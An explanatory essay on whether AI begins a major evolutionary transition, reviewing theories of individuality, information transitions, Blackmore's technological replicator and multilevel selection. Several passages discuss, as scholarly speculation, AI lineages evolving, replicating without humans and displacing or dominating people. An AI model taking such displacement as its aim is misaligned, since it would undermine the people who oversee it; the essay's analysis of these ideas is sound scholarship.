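# Is AI a major evolutionary transition that would make humans parts of a machine culture?

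## Major evolutionary transitions and the claim that AI begins a new one

A major evolutionary transition is a change that created a new kind of whole from parts that were once independent, or a new way of storing and passing on information. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995, in the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and a short article in *Nature*. The usual example is the merger of two microbes into the complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend. In the 2020s several biologists, including Szathmáry, began to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is the start of another transition. Some think people could become parts of the new whole, roughly as mitochondria, which supply a complex cell with energy, are parts of the cell. Others think AI could displace people.

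Discussions of this idea often conflate three questions: whether AI is a major transition, whether humans would be part of the resulting whole, and whether they would still have a function in it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. AI could matter as much as the genetic code did and still leave humans outside the new whole, or humans could be part of it and do essential work.

### Replicators and natural selection

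A replicator is anything that passes on its structure to copies of itself, such as a gene. Natural selection needs individuals that differ from one another and leave offspring that resemble them. If some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, the variants that leave more become more common, and over many generations organisms accumulate features that fit them to their surroundings. An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that selection can act on it.

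Selection can act on units larger or smaller than a single organism. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) compares living things to Russian dolls. Honeybee colonies differ from one another and produce daughter colonies, which resemble the parent because each colony descends from a single queen. Colonies contain bees, bees contain cells, and cells contain chromosomes, which consist of genes, and mitochondria, which still carry remnants of bacterial DNA. Selection can act at each of these levels, and the levels can conflict. A mutation that lets a cell keep dividing when it would normally stop helps that cell's descendants for a while but gives the organism cancer.

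Biologists have no general reason to expect life to grow more complex, and simple microbes still dominate the earth. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes a null hypothesis for the lineages that did grow more complex: nothing can live below a minimum complexity, so lineages that change at random will on average move away from that minimum. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed instead that a few large reorganisations may account for the increase.

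### The list of 1995

Their list has eight entries:

1. From replicating molecules to molecules in compartments: molecules that had copied themselves separately came to share an enclosure, the forerunner of the cell.
2. From independent replicators to chromosomes: separate genes joined into one strand, so that they copied together.
3. From RNA to DNA and protein: RNA had both stored information and done chemical work, and the two jobs went to different molecules.
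4. From prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) to eukaryotes (complex cells with a nucleus): a bacterium most likely came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon, and the pair became one cell.
5. From asexual clones to sexual populations: organisms that had reproduced alone came to need a partner.
6. From single-celled organisms to animals, plants and fungi: cells stayed together in one body and specialised.
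7. From solitary individuals to colonies: animals such as ants and termites formed societies in which most members raise the offspring of a few.
8. From primate societies to human societies: language gave people a second way, besides genes, of passing on information without limit.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that certain features recur across these cases. The best known is that entities that could replicate independently before a transition "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit" after it, a phrase of theirs quoted in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. A mitochondrion, for example, divides only inside a cell.

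The parts stay because they have come to need each other, so nothing else has to keep them from leaving. Szathmáry's account of the genetic code shows how this dependence can arise. In his example, two lines of early cells with partly different codes come together in one cell. Each code can build proteins from some amino acids that the other cannot use. At first neither needs the other's amino acids, but both sets soon become part of the cell's proteins, including the proteins that operate the two codes. From then on neither code can run without the other, and Szathmáry writes that there is "practically no way back".

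A second recurring feature is division of labour. Specialised parts can together achieve what the same number of isolated individuals cannot, and Szathmáry counts this advantage among the main driving forces of the transitions. The split between DNA and protein also shows what a part can gain by giving up reproduction. An RNA enzyme had to be both an effective catalyst and easy to copy, which limited what it could become. Cells do not copy proteins from other proteins, so proteins could evolve a much wider range of shapes and functions.

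Transitions also tend to bring new ways of storing and transmitting information. At first, an inheritance system can typically pass on only a few types, which Szathmáry calls limited heredity. Later it can pass on more types than there will ever be individuals to carry them, which he calls unlimited heredity. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long, with four possible letters at each place, has 4<sup>100</sup> possible forms, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. Human language is unlimited in the same sense, since its words combine into more sentences than anyone could utter.

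Other scholars have drawn up different lists of the great events in evolution. *Early evolution without a tree of life* presents two of them alongside the 1995 list. Nick Lane's ten inventions include photosynthesis, sight and death, while Eugene Koonin's transitions include the origins of viruses and of the animal phyla. Szathmáry concedes that anyone can define a list as they please, but says that what matters is how the items belong together. He adds that nobody claimed every transition would show every common feature. That is a fair reply, but it makes the scheme a loose test for a new candidate, because a defender of AI's place on the list can point to whichever features AI has.

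### New individuals and new information systems

The list is loose because it contains two ideas. One is that independent things join into a new individual, and the other is that life acquires a new way of handling information. In *Major Transitions Minor*, a 1999 review of the popular version of the authors' book, Shalizi separated the cases of banding together from the changes in how replication happens. He found the book convincing on the first, but wrote that on the second the authors were "flailing about in the twilight like everyone else". The biologist David Queller joked that they had written two books, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began".

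Biologists now use "transition in individuality" for the narrower kind of event, in which former individuals become parts of a new evolutionary individual. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), co-written with Szathmáry, states that the wider concept covers two processes that often but not always coincide, the emergence of a new level of individuality and the emergence of a new inheritance system. Both occurred in the first animals and plants, as cells became parts of a body and bodies needed a way for a liver cell, for example, to pass on its cell type to its daughter cells. The move from RNA to DNA and protein is mainly a change in how hereditary information is stored and used.

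The two ideas differ most on the entry for human society with language. Language easily qualifies as an information system, but it is doubtful that human society qualifies as a new individual. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* argues that it does not, because previously free-living entities did not become integrated into a higher-level individual. The same article reproduces a stricter list by the biologist Matthew Herron, who counts only new populations of evolutionary individuals. His list includes colonial animals such as the Portuguese man o' war but not language.

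Rainey judges it "challenging, but not impossible" to argue that humans are the product of a transition in individuality, which seems about right, and some of the contributors whom Carmel and colleagues introduce do argue it. Shalizi groups humans with honeybees as animals that cannot survive and propagate outside a diversified social group, which sounds a lot like the 1995 criterion. But a hive also produces daughter hives that inherit its traits, and most of its members leave reproduction to the queen, whereas human children have two people as parents, whatever else the society around them contributes.

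Calling AI a major transition could mean that it stores and copies information in a new way, as language did, or, more startlingly, that people are becoming parts of a larger individual. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because language counts as a major transition even though its speakers did not have to become parts of a larger individual.

### The revision of 2015

Szathmáry kept both ideas when he rebuilt the theory twenty years later. He called the double approach "a feature rather than a bug", and his new table has separate columns for changes in individuality and changes in information. It lists seven transitions: protocells; the genetic code together with prokaryotic cells; eukaryotic cells; plastids; multicellularity; eusocial animal societies (colonies with castes that do not reproduce); and human societies with natural language. The individuality column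 describes the eukaryotic cell as different cells staying together as a higher-level whole. For human societies, it describes large-scale cooperation among people who are not kin, based on a negotiated division of labour. This reads more like very good cooperation than like a new organism.

He also divided each transition into phases: the formation of the higher-level unit, its maintenance, and its later transformation. This shortened the list, since some of the old entries turned out to be phases of others. Chromosomes became a late step in the formation of protocells, and sex became part of the origin and maintenance of the eukaryotic cell. Szathmáry no longer counted sex as a separate transition because mating pairs do not become parts of a higher-level unit, as cells do, and a mating pair does not produce new mating pairs as units. These two reasons make a useful test for any proposed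 human–AI whole, because they exclude even a mating pair, which is close, cooperative and necessary for reproduction.

Szathmáry added plastids, the bodies that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, to the list. They came from bacteria that began living inside a eukaryotic cell long after such cells were well established, and later some eukaryotes swallowed others that already had plastids. Transitions can therefore repeat and build on the results of earlier ones. Szathmáry also allowed for "limited transitions", which share the usual features but don't lead to a great burst of new species. He thinks some of these may be early stages of major transitions.

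None of this predicts that another transition is due. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), an introduction to research on evolution that keeps producing novelty, reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. It also describes another view, that any particular transition is a matter of chance but some transitions are bound to occur as long as evolution stays open-ended. Even that view gives no reason to expect one in this century, so the case that AI begins one has to rest on what AI systems and their users do.

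### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Queller also sorted the transitions by the kind of partners they join. Fraternal transitions join relatives of one kind, such as the cells of a body or the sisters in an ant colony. Egalitarian transitions join unlike partners. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives the example of the eukaryotic cell, whose nucleus and mitochondria descend from unrelated microbes.

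The two kinds of transition begin with different advantages. Relatives that stay together benefit first from size and only later from division of labour, while unlike partners bring different abilities from the start. The two kinds also limit conflict differently. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but its genes can still be passed on because the egg and sperm cells carry the same genes. Unrelated partners don't share genes in this way. In a lichen, a partnership of a fungus and an alga, a fungal cell can never give rise to an algal cell, so both partners must keep reproducing if the lichen is to persist. Szathmáry concludes that egalitarian transitions, those between unlike partners, leave no room for a reproductive division of labour and are held together by fairness in reproduction.

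Here, "egalitarian" refers to each partner's share in reproduction, not to who is in charge. Szathmáry classes the origin of plastids as egalitarian, but writes in the same paper that one eukaryotic cell "enslaved" another for its ability to photosynthesise.

A union of humans and AI would seem to be egalitarian, since neither could produce the other by ordinary descent. Rainey considers an egalitarian transition with AI likely and a fraternal one, with people living like bees in a hive, improbable. More recently, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) proposed another category for cases where a lineage generates the component it later incorporates. AI would be a candidate because humans made it.

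### The claim about AI

The idea that people might live as dependants of machines is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people destroyed their more recent machines after a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving and would come to rule. The scholar answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees either. He wonders whether humans might become like domestic animals to the machines, treated well because they are useful, or whether a human might become a parasite on them, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

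The present-day claim comes in three versions. Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argue that humans could become subordinate parts of a single human–AI individual. People might provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry says in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that such systems could "replace or at least dominate humans". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, sees AI as the next in a long series of partnerships that have made life and intelligence larger, with humans as partners in it.

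Incorporation here means that humans survive as parts of a larger individual, while displacement means that AI lineages dominate or replace humans without containing them. The two outcomes need different evidence. Incorporation requires a transition in individuality in which humans and AI form a whole that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Displacement requires only that AI systems evolve and compete successfully for things that people need.

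Szathmáry calls the displacement of humans by AI a major transition, but the older theory gives replacement no special role. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* cautions that a "transition" does not mean that more complex organisms replace simpler ones, since the two come to coexist, as bacteria still do with animals. If AI drove humans out, that by itself would resemble one species eliminating another, which is common in ordinary evolution. It would count as a major transition only if the AI lineages were also a new kind of individual or brought a new kind of inheritance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) similarly allows that a new realm of intelligent life would count as a major transition, and that a co-evolving symbiosis of humans and machines definitely would. But it finds that present trends, such as growing complexity and teams of AI agents,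 have small-scale counterparts in everyday evolution and are not yet evidence of a transition.

Writers on AI use the term "vestigial" loosely. A vestigial part is one that a lineage keeps after the part has lost most or all of its former function, like the eyes of blind cavefish. A part can be specialised, subordinate or dependent without being vestigial. Worker bees are specialised and mitochondria cannot live alone, but the hive and the cell would die without them. So even a complete case that humans were being incorporated into a machine culture would not show that they were becoming vestigial without separate evidence that they were losing their functions.

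"Machine Culture", a 2023 paper by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, defines machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines". In the paper's account, machines take part in all three steps by which culture evolves. Generative models add new variants, such as images or strategies in the game of Go; chatbots pass on what they have learned from human writing; and recommendation algorithms help select what people see and copy. Much of culture already fits the definition, but living in a machine culture does not make a person part of a machine. A person would become a part in the biological sense only if the larger whole reproduced and the person's own reproduction depended on it.

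## Theory: AI as a new way of storing and copying information

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999) themselves suggested in *The origins of life* that language may not be the last major transition, and that people may already be living through another as they store and transmit information electronically. Such a transition wouldn't require people to become parts of something larger. If a new information system is enough for a major transition, AI could reasonably count as one, or at least as part of one that began with computers.

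Maynard Smith's first paper on major evolutionary transitions dealt only with how one level of life, such as cells, gave rise to the next, such as bodies, according to *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues, 2025). The 1995 book added information to the theory. The field has since shifted its focus to new individuals, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. La and colleagues note that the genetic code, like language, changed how information is passed on without changing the unit that selection acts on.

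Some writers outside biology still use the older reading. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025), a paper on organising data, calls digitalisation the latest in a long history of information transitions. It quotes Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's thesis that evolution depends on "changes in the information that is passed between generations". Most digital copying happens between contemporaries, as when someone forwards a video to a friend, but computers also pass information from one generation to the next, so they meet the condition. Books meet it too, and neither writing nor printing has its own entry on the 1995 list, so a defender of the electronic transition needs to explain what computers add.

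### Nerves and writing

In a 2006 paper, "The evolution of information in the major transitions", Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb argued that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had concentrated too much on DNA. Organisms also pass on information through chemical marks that maintain a cell's type, through behaviour that the young learn from their elders and, in humans, through symbols. On this view, the nervous system counts as a major transition because it allowed animals to learn from one another. Shalizi notes that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry left it out because they felt incompetent to deal with it. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* describes the nervous system as a long-recognised candidate and argues that the theory should include transitions other than the formation of new evolutionary individuals.

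If the nervous system does count, it is a good example of an information transition inside existing individuals. Animals had bodies before they had brains, and nerves changed what they could learn and pass on without fusing them together.

Writing is a closer precedent for computers. It let information outlast the person who produced it and let strangers copy it centuries later, but it did not change how people reproduce. Writing appeared along with the first city-states, and the ecologist Yohay Carmel treats the two together as one of six steps by which human societies may have moved towards a larger individual. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects that people in such societies came to need each other more, but the societies did not begin to reproduce as wholes. Even if Carmel is right, the organisation of the city, rather than writing, would have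 joined people into a larger individual, since many people have learned to read without joining a city-state.

### Digital information in the biosphere

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, made a much more detailed case that digital information belongs in the series. They took the properties of biological replicators one at a time and asked whether digital information shares them. Their comparison, which they describe as indicative, includes these values:

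| | RNA | DNA | Human culture | Digital code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of copying | RNA letters | DNA letters | Sounds and written signs | Bits |
| Error rate | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-10</sup> | High in speech, lower for scribes, low in print | About 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-17</sup> |
| Maximum size | 1,700 to 30,000 letters | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> letters | One word to 10<sup>8</sup> words | Far more than 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits |

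The error rates are the strongest part of the comparison. Claude Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired if the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity, so engineers can choose how faithfully a computer copies. The last row is less convincing because it compares the sizes of single RNA and DNA genomes, which organisms copy as a unit, with the capacity of a planned storage facility. Nobody copies a whole storage facility at once and has the copies compete with each other.

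Digital information also varies and undergoes a kind of selection, since messages that many people forward become more common. Most of the changes are deliberate. Gillings and colleagues cite over 750 million edits to Wikipedia, few of them random. They therefore call the process more Lamarckian than Darwinian, meaning that acquired changes pass directly to the next copy. HUN-REN reports that Steels, Szathmáry's co-author on evolvable AI, is alarmed by the prospect of AI systems inheriting acquired traits, because they would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Digital code also affects the world, as genes do through bodies. By 2016, algorithms were already setting prices, assigning work to employees and choosing what people saw online.

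The paper's best-known figures compare quantities of information. It estimates that the world stored about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes of digital information in 2014, roughly 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. The DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> bytes, so digital storage would have to grow more than a quadrillionfold to match it. Gillings and colleagues calculated that this would take about 110 years at a growth rate of 30 to 38% a year. That result holds only at the top of the range. At 30%, it would take about 135 years.

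It is also unclear what the comparison measures. The DNA total includes trillions of nearly identical genomes in a single human body, and the digital total includes every duplicate of a popular film. Both totals measure the volume of stored information, so an archive that nobody opens adds to the digital total even though it doesn't evolve.

The paper's second argument is that these changes have come faster over time. Complex cells appeared about a billion years after DNA, and animals with nervous systems about two billion years after that. Language followed 500 million years later, writing after another 100,000 years, and printing after another 4,500. Nearly all the information that people store with technology then became digital in under 30 years. Some of this acceleration is probably real, but some comes from the choice of events. The timeline includes the printing press but omits photosynthesis,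 and any history that gets more detailed as it nears the present will seem to speed up.

Gillings and colleagues conclude that a major transition merging technology, biology and society is already under way. Digital and biological information could compete through natural selection, they argue, or form a superorganism with a low-conflict division of labour. As evidence of this merger, they cite cochlear implants, autopilots and AI-controlled electricity grids. They add that one in three American marriages began online, so algorithms now play a role in human reproduction. These examples show people relying on machines, but a couple who met through a dating site do not pass the site on to their children, and the site can spread without them.

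The paper's argument that a new information system could lead to a superorganism relies on a remark it quotes from Queller, that new ways of passing on information often appear when "lower-level units coalesce into cohesive higher-level ones". This fits the first animals, whose cells needed new ways to pass on their types once they lived together. In such cases the units joined first and the new information system followed. Computers, like language, are an exception because they appeared without any prior joining. Queller's pattern therefore gives no reason to expect that people and machines will coalesce later, though it doesn't rule that out.

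### Blackmore's third replicator

In many of these examples people still do the choosing. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in talks and essays from 2008 onwards, asked what happens when they no longer do. Her argument starts from the principle that evolution will occur wherever something copies information with variation and selection, whatever the information is made of. It then has three steps:

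1. Genes were the first replicator. Organisms copy them, and selection among organisms decides which genes spread.
2. When our ancestors began to imitate one another, habits, tunes and techniques became a second replicator. Richard Dawkins had named these units memes in 1976. Brains did the copying, and Blackmore thinks that memes in turn favoured brains that were better at imitating.
3. People then built machines that copy information. Once machines also produce the variants and select among them, without a person doing any of the three jobs, a third replicator exists. Blackmore called its units "temes", and later "tremes", for technological memes.

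Each replicator in this account emerges from equipment that the previous one helped to build. Blackmore uses this to answer the question about books. A printing press copies text that an author has written and a publisher has chosen, whereas a computer can in principle write, choose and copy text itself.

In 2008 the third step was hard to defend, because people wrote nearly everything that search engines sorted. It is much easier to defend now that machines help to produce, pass on and select culture, as Brinkmann and colleagues describe. But this help falls short of what Blackmore requires, because people still write prompts, pick outputs and decide which models to keep.

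A common objection to memes is that people rarely copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they understood, so it's doubtful that ideas are fixed enough to count as replicators. A trained AI model avoids this problem because it is stored as computer files, which can be copied exactly. Most chatbot text still has the problem, because the model composes something new, much as a person does when retelling a story. So the model is a better candidate for the third replicator than most of what it produces.

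For now, machines need people to build, repair and power them. Blackmore thinks that if they came to make and maintain themselves, they could carry on without us, even on a planet where humans could no longer live. *Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information inside and outside biology, describes AI as moving towards replication with no human involvement, "except perhaps the provision of energy". However, copying software is much easier than making the chips it runs on, and Blackmore's condition requires machines to do both.

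If Blackmore is right, people would become hosts, and might later not even be hosts. A host need not be part of what it hosts. The common cold virus, for example, depends on people to spread, but people and the virus have separate offspring. Her argument therefore points towards machine culture displacing people more than incorporating them.

### Agüera y Arcas on growth by merger

Agüera y Arcas reaches a friendlier conclusion because he starts from how life becomes more complex. Antikythera's *Origins*, an online chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, builds on the view, championed by the biologist Lynn Margulis, that the complex cell arose when one microbe took in another. Agüera y Arcas argues that mutation and selection can adjust an existing design, such as a finch's beak, but that the large gains in complexity come when things that already persist or copy themselves join into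 something bigger. He sees the same pattern in technology. A spear combines a stone point, a shaft and a binding, which nobody could have made by adjusting the stone point alone.

In late 2023, his team at Google began an experiment to test part of this idea. They filled a simulated "soup" with thousands of tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two tapes at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and separated them again. Because the code and data were on the same tape, a program could rewrite itself or its neighbour. In the programming language they used, called bff, only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so about 2.7% of the initial bytes were instructions and most encounters did nothing at first.

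After millions of encounters, the tapes began to copy themselves. In Agüera y Arcas's account, single instructions first occasionally produced other instructions. Then groups of instructions formed that promoted one another, followed by short programs that copied stretches of tape, often to the wrong place. In a run he describes in Nautilus, these imperfect copiers were competing by about two million encounters, and a program that copied the whole tape emerged at about 5.6 million. In another run, the change came at fifteen million. The number of operations per encounter rose from a couple to thousands, because copying a tape requires a loop that runs many times.

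This also happened when the team switched off random mutation. The new programs came from fragments of code that overwrote and combined with one another, and the first whole-tape copiers contained modified pieces of earlier, worse copiers. The team got similar results in other programming languages and in a version where tapes sat on a grid and could interact only with their neighbours.

This is decent evidence that copying can begin without anyone designing the copiers, and that mergers can build larger copiers from smaller ones. But the team fixed the length of the tapes, brought them together and gave them a working computer that required no energy. A successful fragment therefore already had a container and a partner to copy itself into. The soup also contains nothing that resembles a person, an AI model or the relation between them.

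Selection still plays a large part when evolution proceeds by merger. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry insisted that evolution reaches a major transition by gradual steps, each useful at the time, and Shalizi reports that they rejected Margulis's idea that symbiosis alone can explain adaptation. The soup fits their view as well as hers, since combinations that copied poorly soon disappeared.

In a conversation in *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas tells the philosopher Benjamin Bratton that a lasting symbiosis of human and machine intelligence would be something like a ninth transition. Asked for a criterion, he suggests how much the change matters on a planetary scale. He regards the famous transitions as the largest in a continuous range of mergers, down to the one between termites and the gut microbes that digest their wood.

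The Industrial Revolution also meets that standard, and he does call it a major transition, a symbiosis of humans and machines that helped the population grow from one billion to eight. AI easily meets the same standard. But although people and steam engines came to depend on each other, they never became a single thing that reproduces. If that counts as a merger, people can be in a merger without being parts in the biological sense.

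Agüera y Arcas also rejects the idea that the new entity will replace us because, he says, "everything persists". Bacteria are still here two billion years after complex cells appeared, and they have more places to live than before, including animal guts. He accepts that there have been die-offs and aggressive symbioses, but he thinks people who expect replacement wrongly apply the logic of two monkeys fighting over a mate to relations between species.

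The history of bacteria gives weaker support than he suggests. Bacteria are a huge group that can survive the loss of many species, whereas humans are one species. The free-living bacteria also persisted because they stayed outside the new cell. The lineage that went inside became mitochondria and can no longer live alone, so its history is a better guide to what persisting as a part might mean. In his own experiment, too, fragments that ended up in a successful copier lasted, but programs that copied too slowly disappeared as others overwrote them.

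## Theory: what turns a collection of parts into one individual

Agüera y Arcas counts any lasting and consequential partnership as a merger, but a transition in individuality requires more. In an article with the same title as the 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha proposes reserving the term "major transition" for this narrower kind of event. He would remove the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and language from the book's list, partly because events of a single kind might share an explanation, while a list of all important events probably would not. His definition excludes by fiat the possibility that AI is a major transition because it is an information system. But biologists have fairly exact tests for the remaining question of whether humans and AI could become parts of one individual.

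### Lewontin's three conditions

The basic test of whether a collection of parts is one individual is whether it meets the requirements for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin described in 1970: variation, heredity, and differences in fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. These requirements aren't specific to genes or organisms, so in principle they can apply to a partnership between a person and a machine. But the collectives themselves must meet them, as honeybee colonies do. It would not be enough for the individual bees to meet them.

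It can be hard to tell whether a collective has reproduced. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives the example of a buffalo herd that grows and then splits in two. The buffalo have certainly reproduced, but it is unclear whether the herd has. If it hasn't, a sceptic could also deny that humans reproduce, since a human birth is also a matter of cells multiplying and ending up in a certain arrangement.

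Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, identifies three marks of collective reproduction, each a matter of degree. The first is a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to one cell or a few. The second is reproductive specialisation, where only some parts can give rise to a new whole. The third is overall integration. Humans score high on all three. An oak has much less reproductive specialisation, since every branch can make its own pollen and seeds. Slime moulds form when many separate amoebae crawl together, so they have no bottleneck, though some of their cells specialise. A buffalo herd scores low on all three.

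These marks fit relatives better than unlike partners, for whom it matters more whether pairs produce new pairs. Some lichens shed fragments that contain both the fungus and the alga, but the fungus can also release spores alone, which then have to meet a suitable alga. In a looser partnership, at least ten species of goby, a small fish, share burrows with shrimp. The gobies and shrimp reproduce separately, so Godfrey-Smith finds it a stretch to say that the pair reproduces. People and their AI systems currently look a lot like the goby and the shrimp, since people have children and companies copy software.

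Rainey points out that selection among collectives cannot explain how collectives began to reproduce, because that selection requires collectives that already reproduce. Rainey proposes that the process starts with a scaffold, meaning outside conditions that make collectives vary, reproduce and inherit traits before they can do so by themselves.

### Counting members and counting offspring groups

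A group can succeed in two senses. Suppose ten cells living together leave thirty descendants. If the thirty scatter and join other groups, the original group was a good place for a cell to live, but the group itself has no offspring. If the thirty form three new groups of ten, each resembling the original, the group has reproduced.

John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two kinds of multilevel selection in 1988, according to Michod (2022), *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*. Biologists measure a group's success by the number of offspring its members leave in multilevel selection 1, and by the number of offspring groups it leaves in multilevel selection 2. Okasha later used the distinction to describe how a transition proceeds. At first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Then it is only proportional to that average. By the end it is no longer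 proportional, because it is measured by the number of new groups the group leaves.

The distinction matters for AI because it is much easier to find groups whose members do well than groups that produce new groups. People in groups that use AI heavily might become richer than others, or have more children, without any of those groups producing another. That would show that the group is a good environment for its members, as a town with clean water is.

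### The Price equation

Selection can act within groups and between groups at the same time, and the two can pull in opposite directions. In the early 1970s George Price found an equation that adds them up. For a trait such as cooperation, *The Price Equation Program* gives it in this form:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, and Δp̄ is the change in their share of the whole population. A group's relative fitness, w, is its offspring per member divided by the population average. The first term on the right is the covariance between w and p, which is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to have more offspring per member. The second is the average change in p within groups, with each group weighted by its fitness.

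In one hypothetical example, a group of ten has 8 cooperators and another group of ten has 2; the rest are defectors. Everyone benefits from the cooperators in their group, so a defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the fraction of the group that cooperates. Cooperating reduces an individual's offspring by 0.5. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

| | First group | Second group | Both |
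|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators at the start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| All offspring | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Offspring who cooperate | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Share of cooperators afterwards | 0.764 | 0.138 | 0.531 |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators produces 22 of the 35 offspring. Dividing each group's offspring by the mean of 17.5 gives relative fitnesses of 1.257 and 0.743. The between-group term is +0.077 and the within-group term is -0.046, which add up to the 0.031 rise in the cooperators' overall share.

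This gain doesn't last if the same two groups persist. The cooperators' overall share peaks at about 0.58 in the third generation and then falls, because their share within each group is always shrinking. Cooperation survives only if new groups keep forming in a way that restores the differences between groups.

The example also counts members rather than offspring groups, so it is a case of multilevel selection 1. The between-group term can be positive even if neither group reproduces, so a positive term doesn't show that the groups are individuals.

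A positive between-group term in the equation doesn't show that the groups matter. Michod borrows an example from the biologist George Williams, in which deer that differ in running speed happen to fall into separate herds. Some herds will by chance contain faster deer and survive better, so the between-group term is positive, although no deer runs faster because of its herd. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues more generally that the equation's two terms alone can't determine the level at which selection acts, because that depends on the process that produced the numbers. For instance, if companies that used more AI grew faster, it might be because companies that were already good bought more AI.

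Biologists can often make the same calculations using kin selection, in which a gene spreads by helping relatives that carry it. *Price's equation made clear* treats kin selection and group selection as two ways of describing one process. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most biologists accept this but a growing number do not. The dispute hardly matters for people and AI, since they are not kin.

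### Bottlenecks, policing and reproductive division of labour

A group becomes more of an individual as the within-group term shrinks, and organisms have several ways of shrinking it.

With a bottleneck, each group starts from one founder, so its members are nearly alike and selection within the group has little variation to act on. In the example, one group would then be all cooperators and leave 25 offspring, while the other would be all defectors and leave 10. The cooperators' share would rise from 0.5 to 0.714, only through the between-group term. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, describe the same effect in a giraffe. A giraffe grows from a single cell, so its cells don't compete with one another for places in the next generation, although giraffes do.

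The founding group may have to be very small. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* examined an extreme form of cooperation in which helping destroys the helper. The gain between groups and the loss within them were equal when groups averaged about 1.5 founders. With more founders, the loss was larger.

Policing reduces what a defector gains, as when honeybee workers keep one another from laying eggs. If policing cut the defectors' advantage in the example from 0.5 offspring to 0.1, the within-group loss would fall from 0.046 to about 0.010, and the cooperators' share would reach 0.6. This calculation leaves out the time and energy that policing takes, which Michod's models include as a loss to the group.

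A reproductive division of labour works differently. Early in life, an animal sets aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A selfish mutant cell in the liver can still multiply and do harm, but it can't pass its mutation to the next generation.

Michod and Denis Roze modelled how a germ line could evolve. In their model, cells either cooperate or defect, and defectors divide 10% faster. Cooperators mutate into defectors at a rate of 0.003 per division, and groups with more cooperators produce more offspring. A second gene sets some cells aside as a germ line, which divides for 5 units of time while the rest of the body divides for 40. Because the germ line divides for less time, defectors have fewer chances to arise among the cells that start the next generation.

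In the run Michod presents, the germ-line gene spread through the population within 60 generations, carried along by the cooperators it protected. The share of cooperators rose from almost zero to over 0.9. The heritability of group fitness, or how much a group's reproductive success carried over to its offspring, rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Change within the groups dropped from about 0.4 to almost zero.

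Michod offers this as an answer to Rainey and Silvia De Monte, who had objected that theories of multilevel selection describe populations before and after a transition without explaining how selection moves up a level. It is a partial answer. In the model, groups become much better at passing on their traits, but they reproduce in a crude way from the start, because their cells stay together and they produce the cells that found new groups.

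### Transfer of fitness and de-Darwinization

Michod describes such a transition as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. A cell that gives up dividing in order to swim or digest food lowers its own reproduction and raises the group's. Late in the process, the group's fitness is no longer the average fitness of its cells, which Michod calls decoupling.

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that this cannot literally happen. If bodies contain 1,000 cells on average, 100 bodies contain 100,000 cells and 200 bodies contain 200,000. As long as the average size holds steady, the number of cells and the number of bodies must grow at the same rate over the long run.

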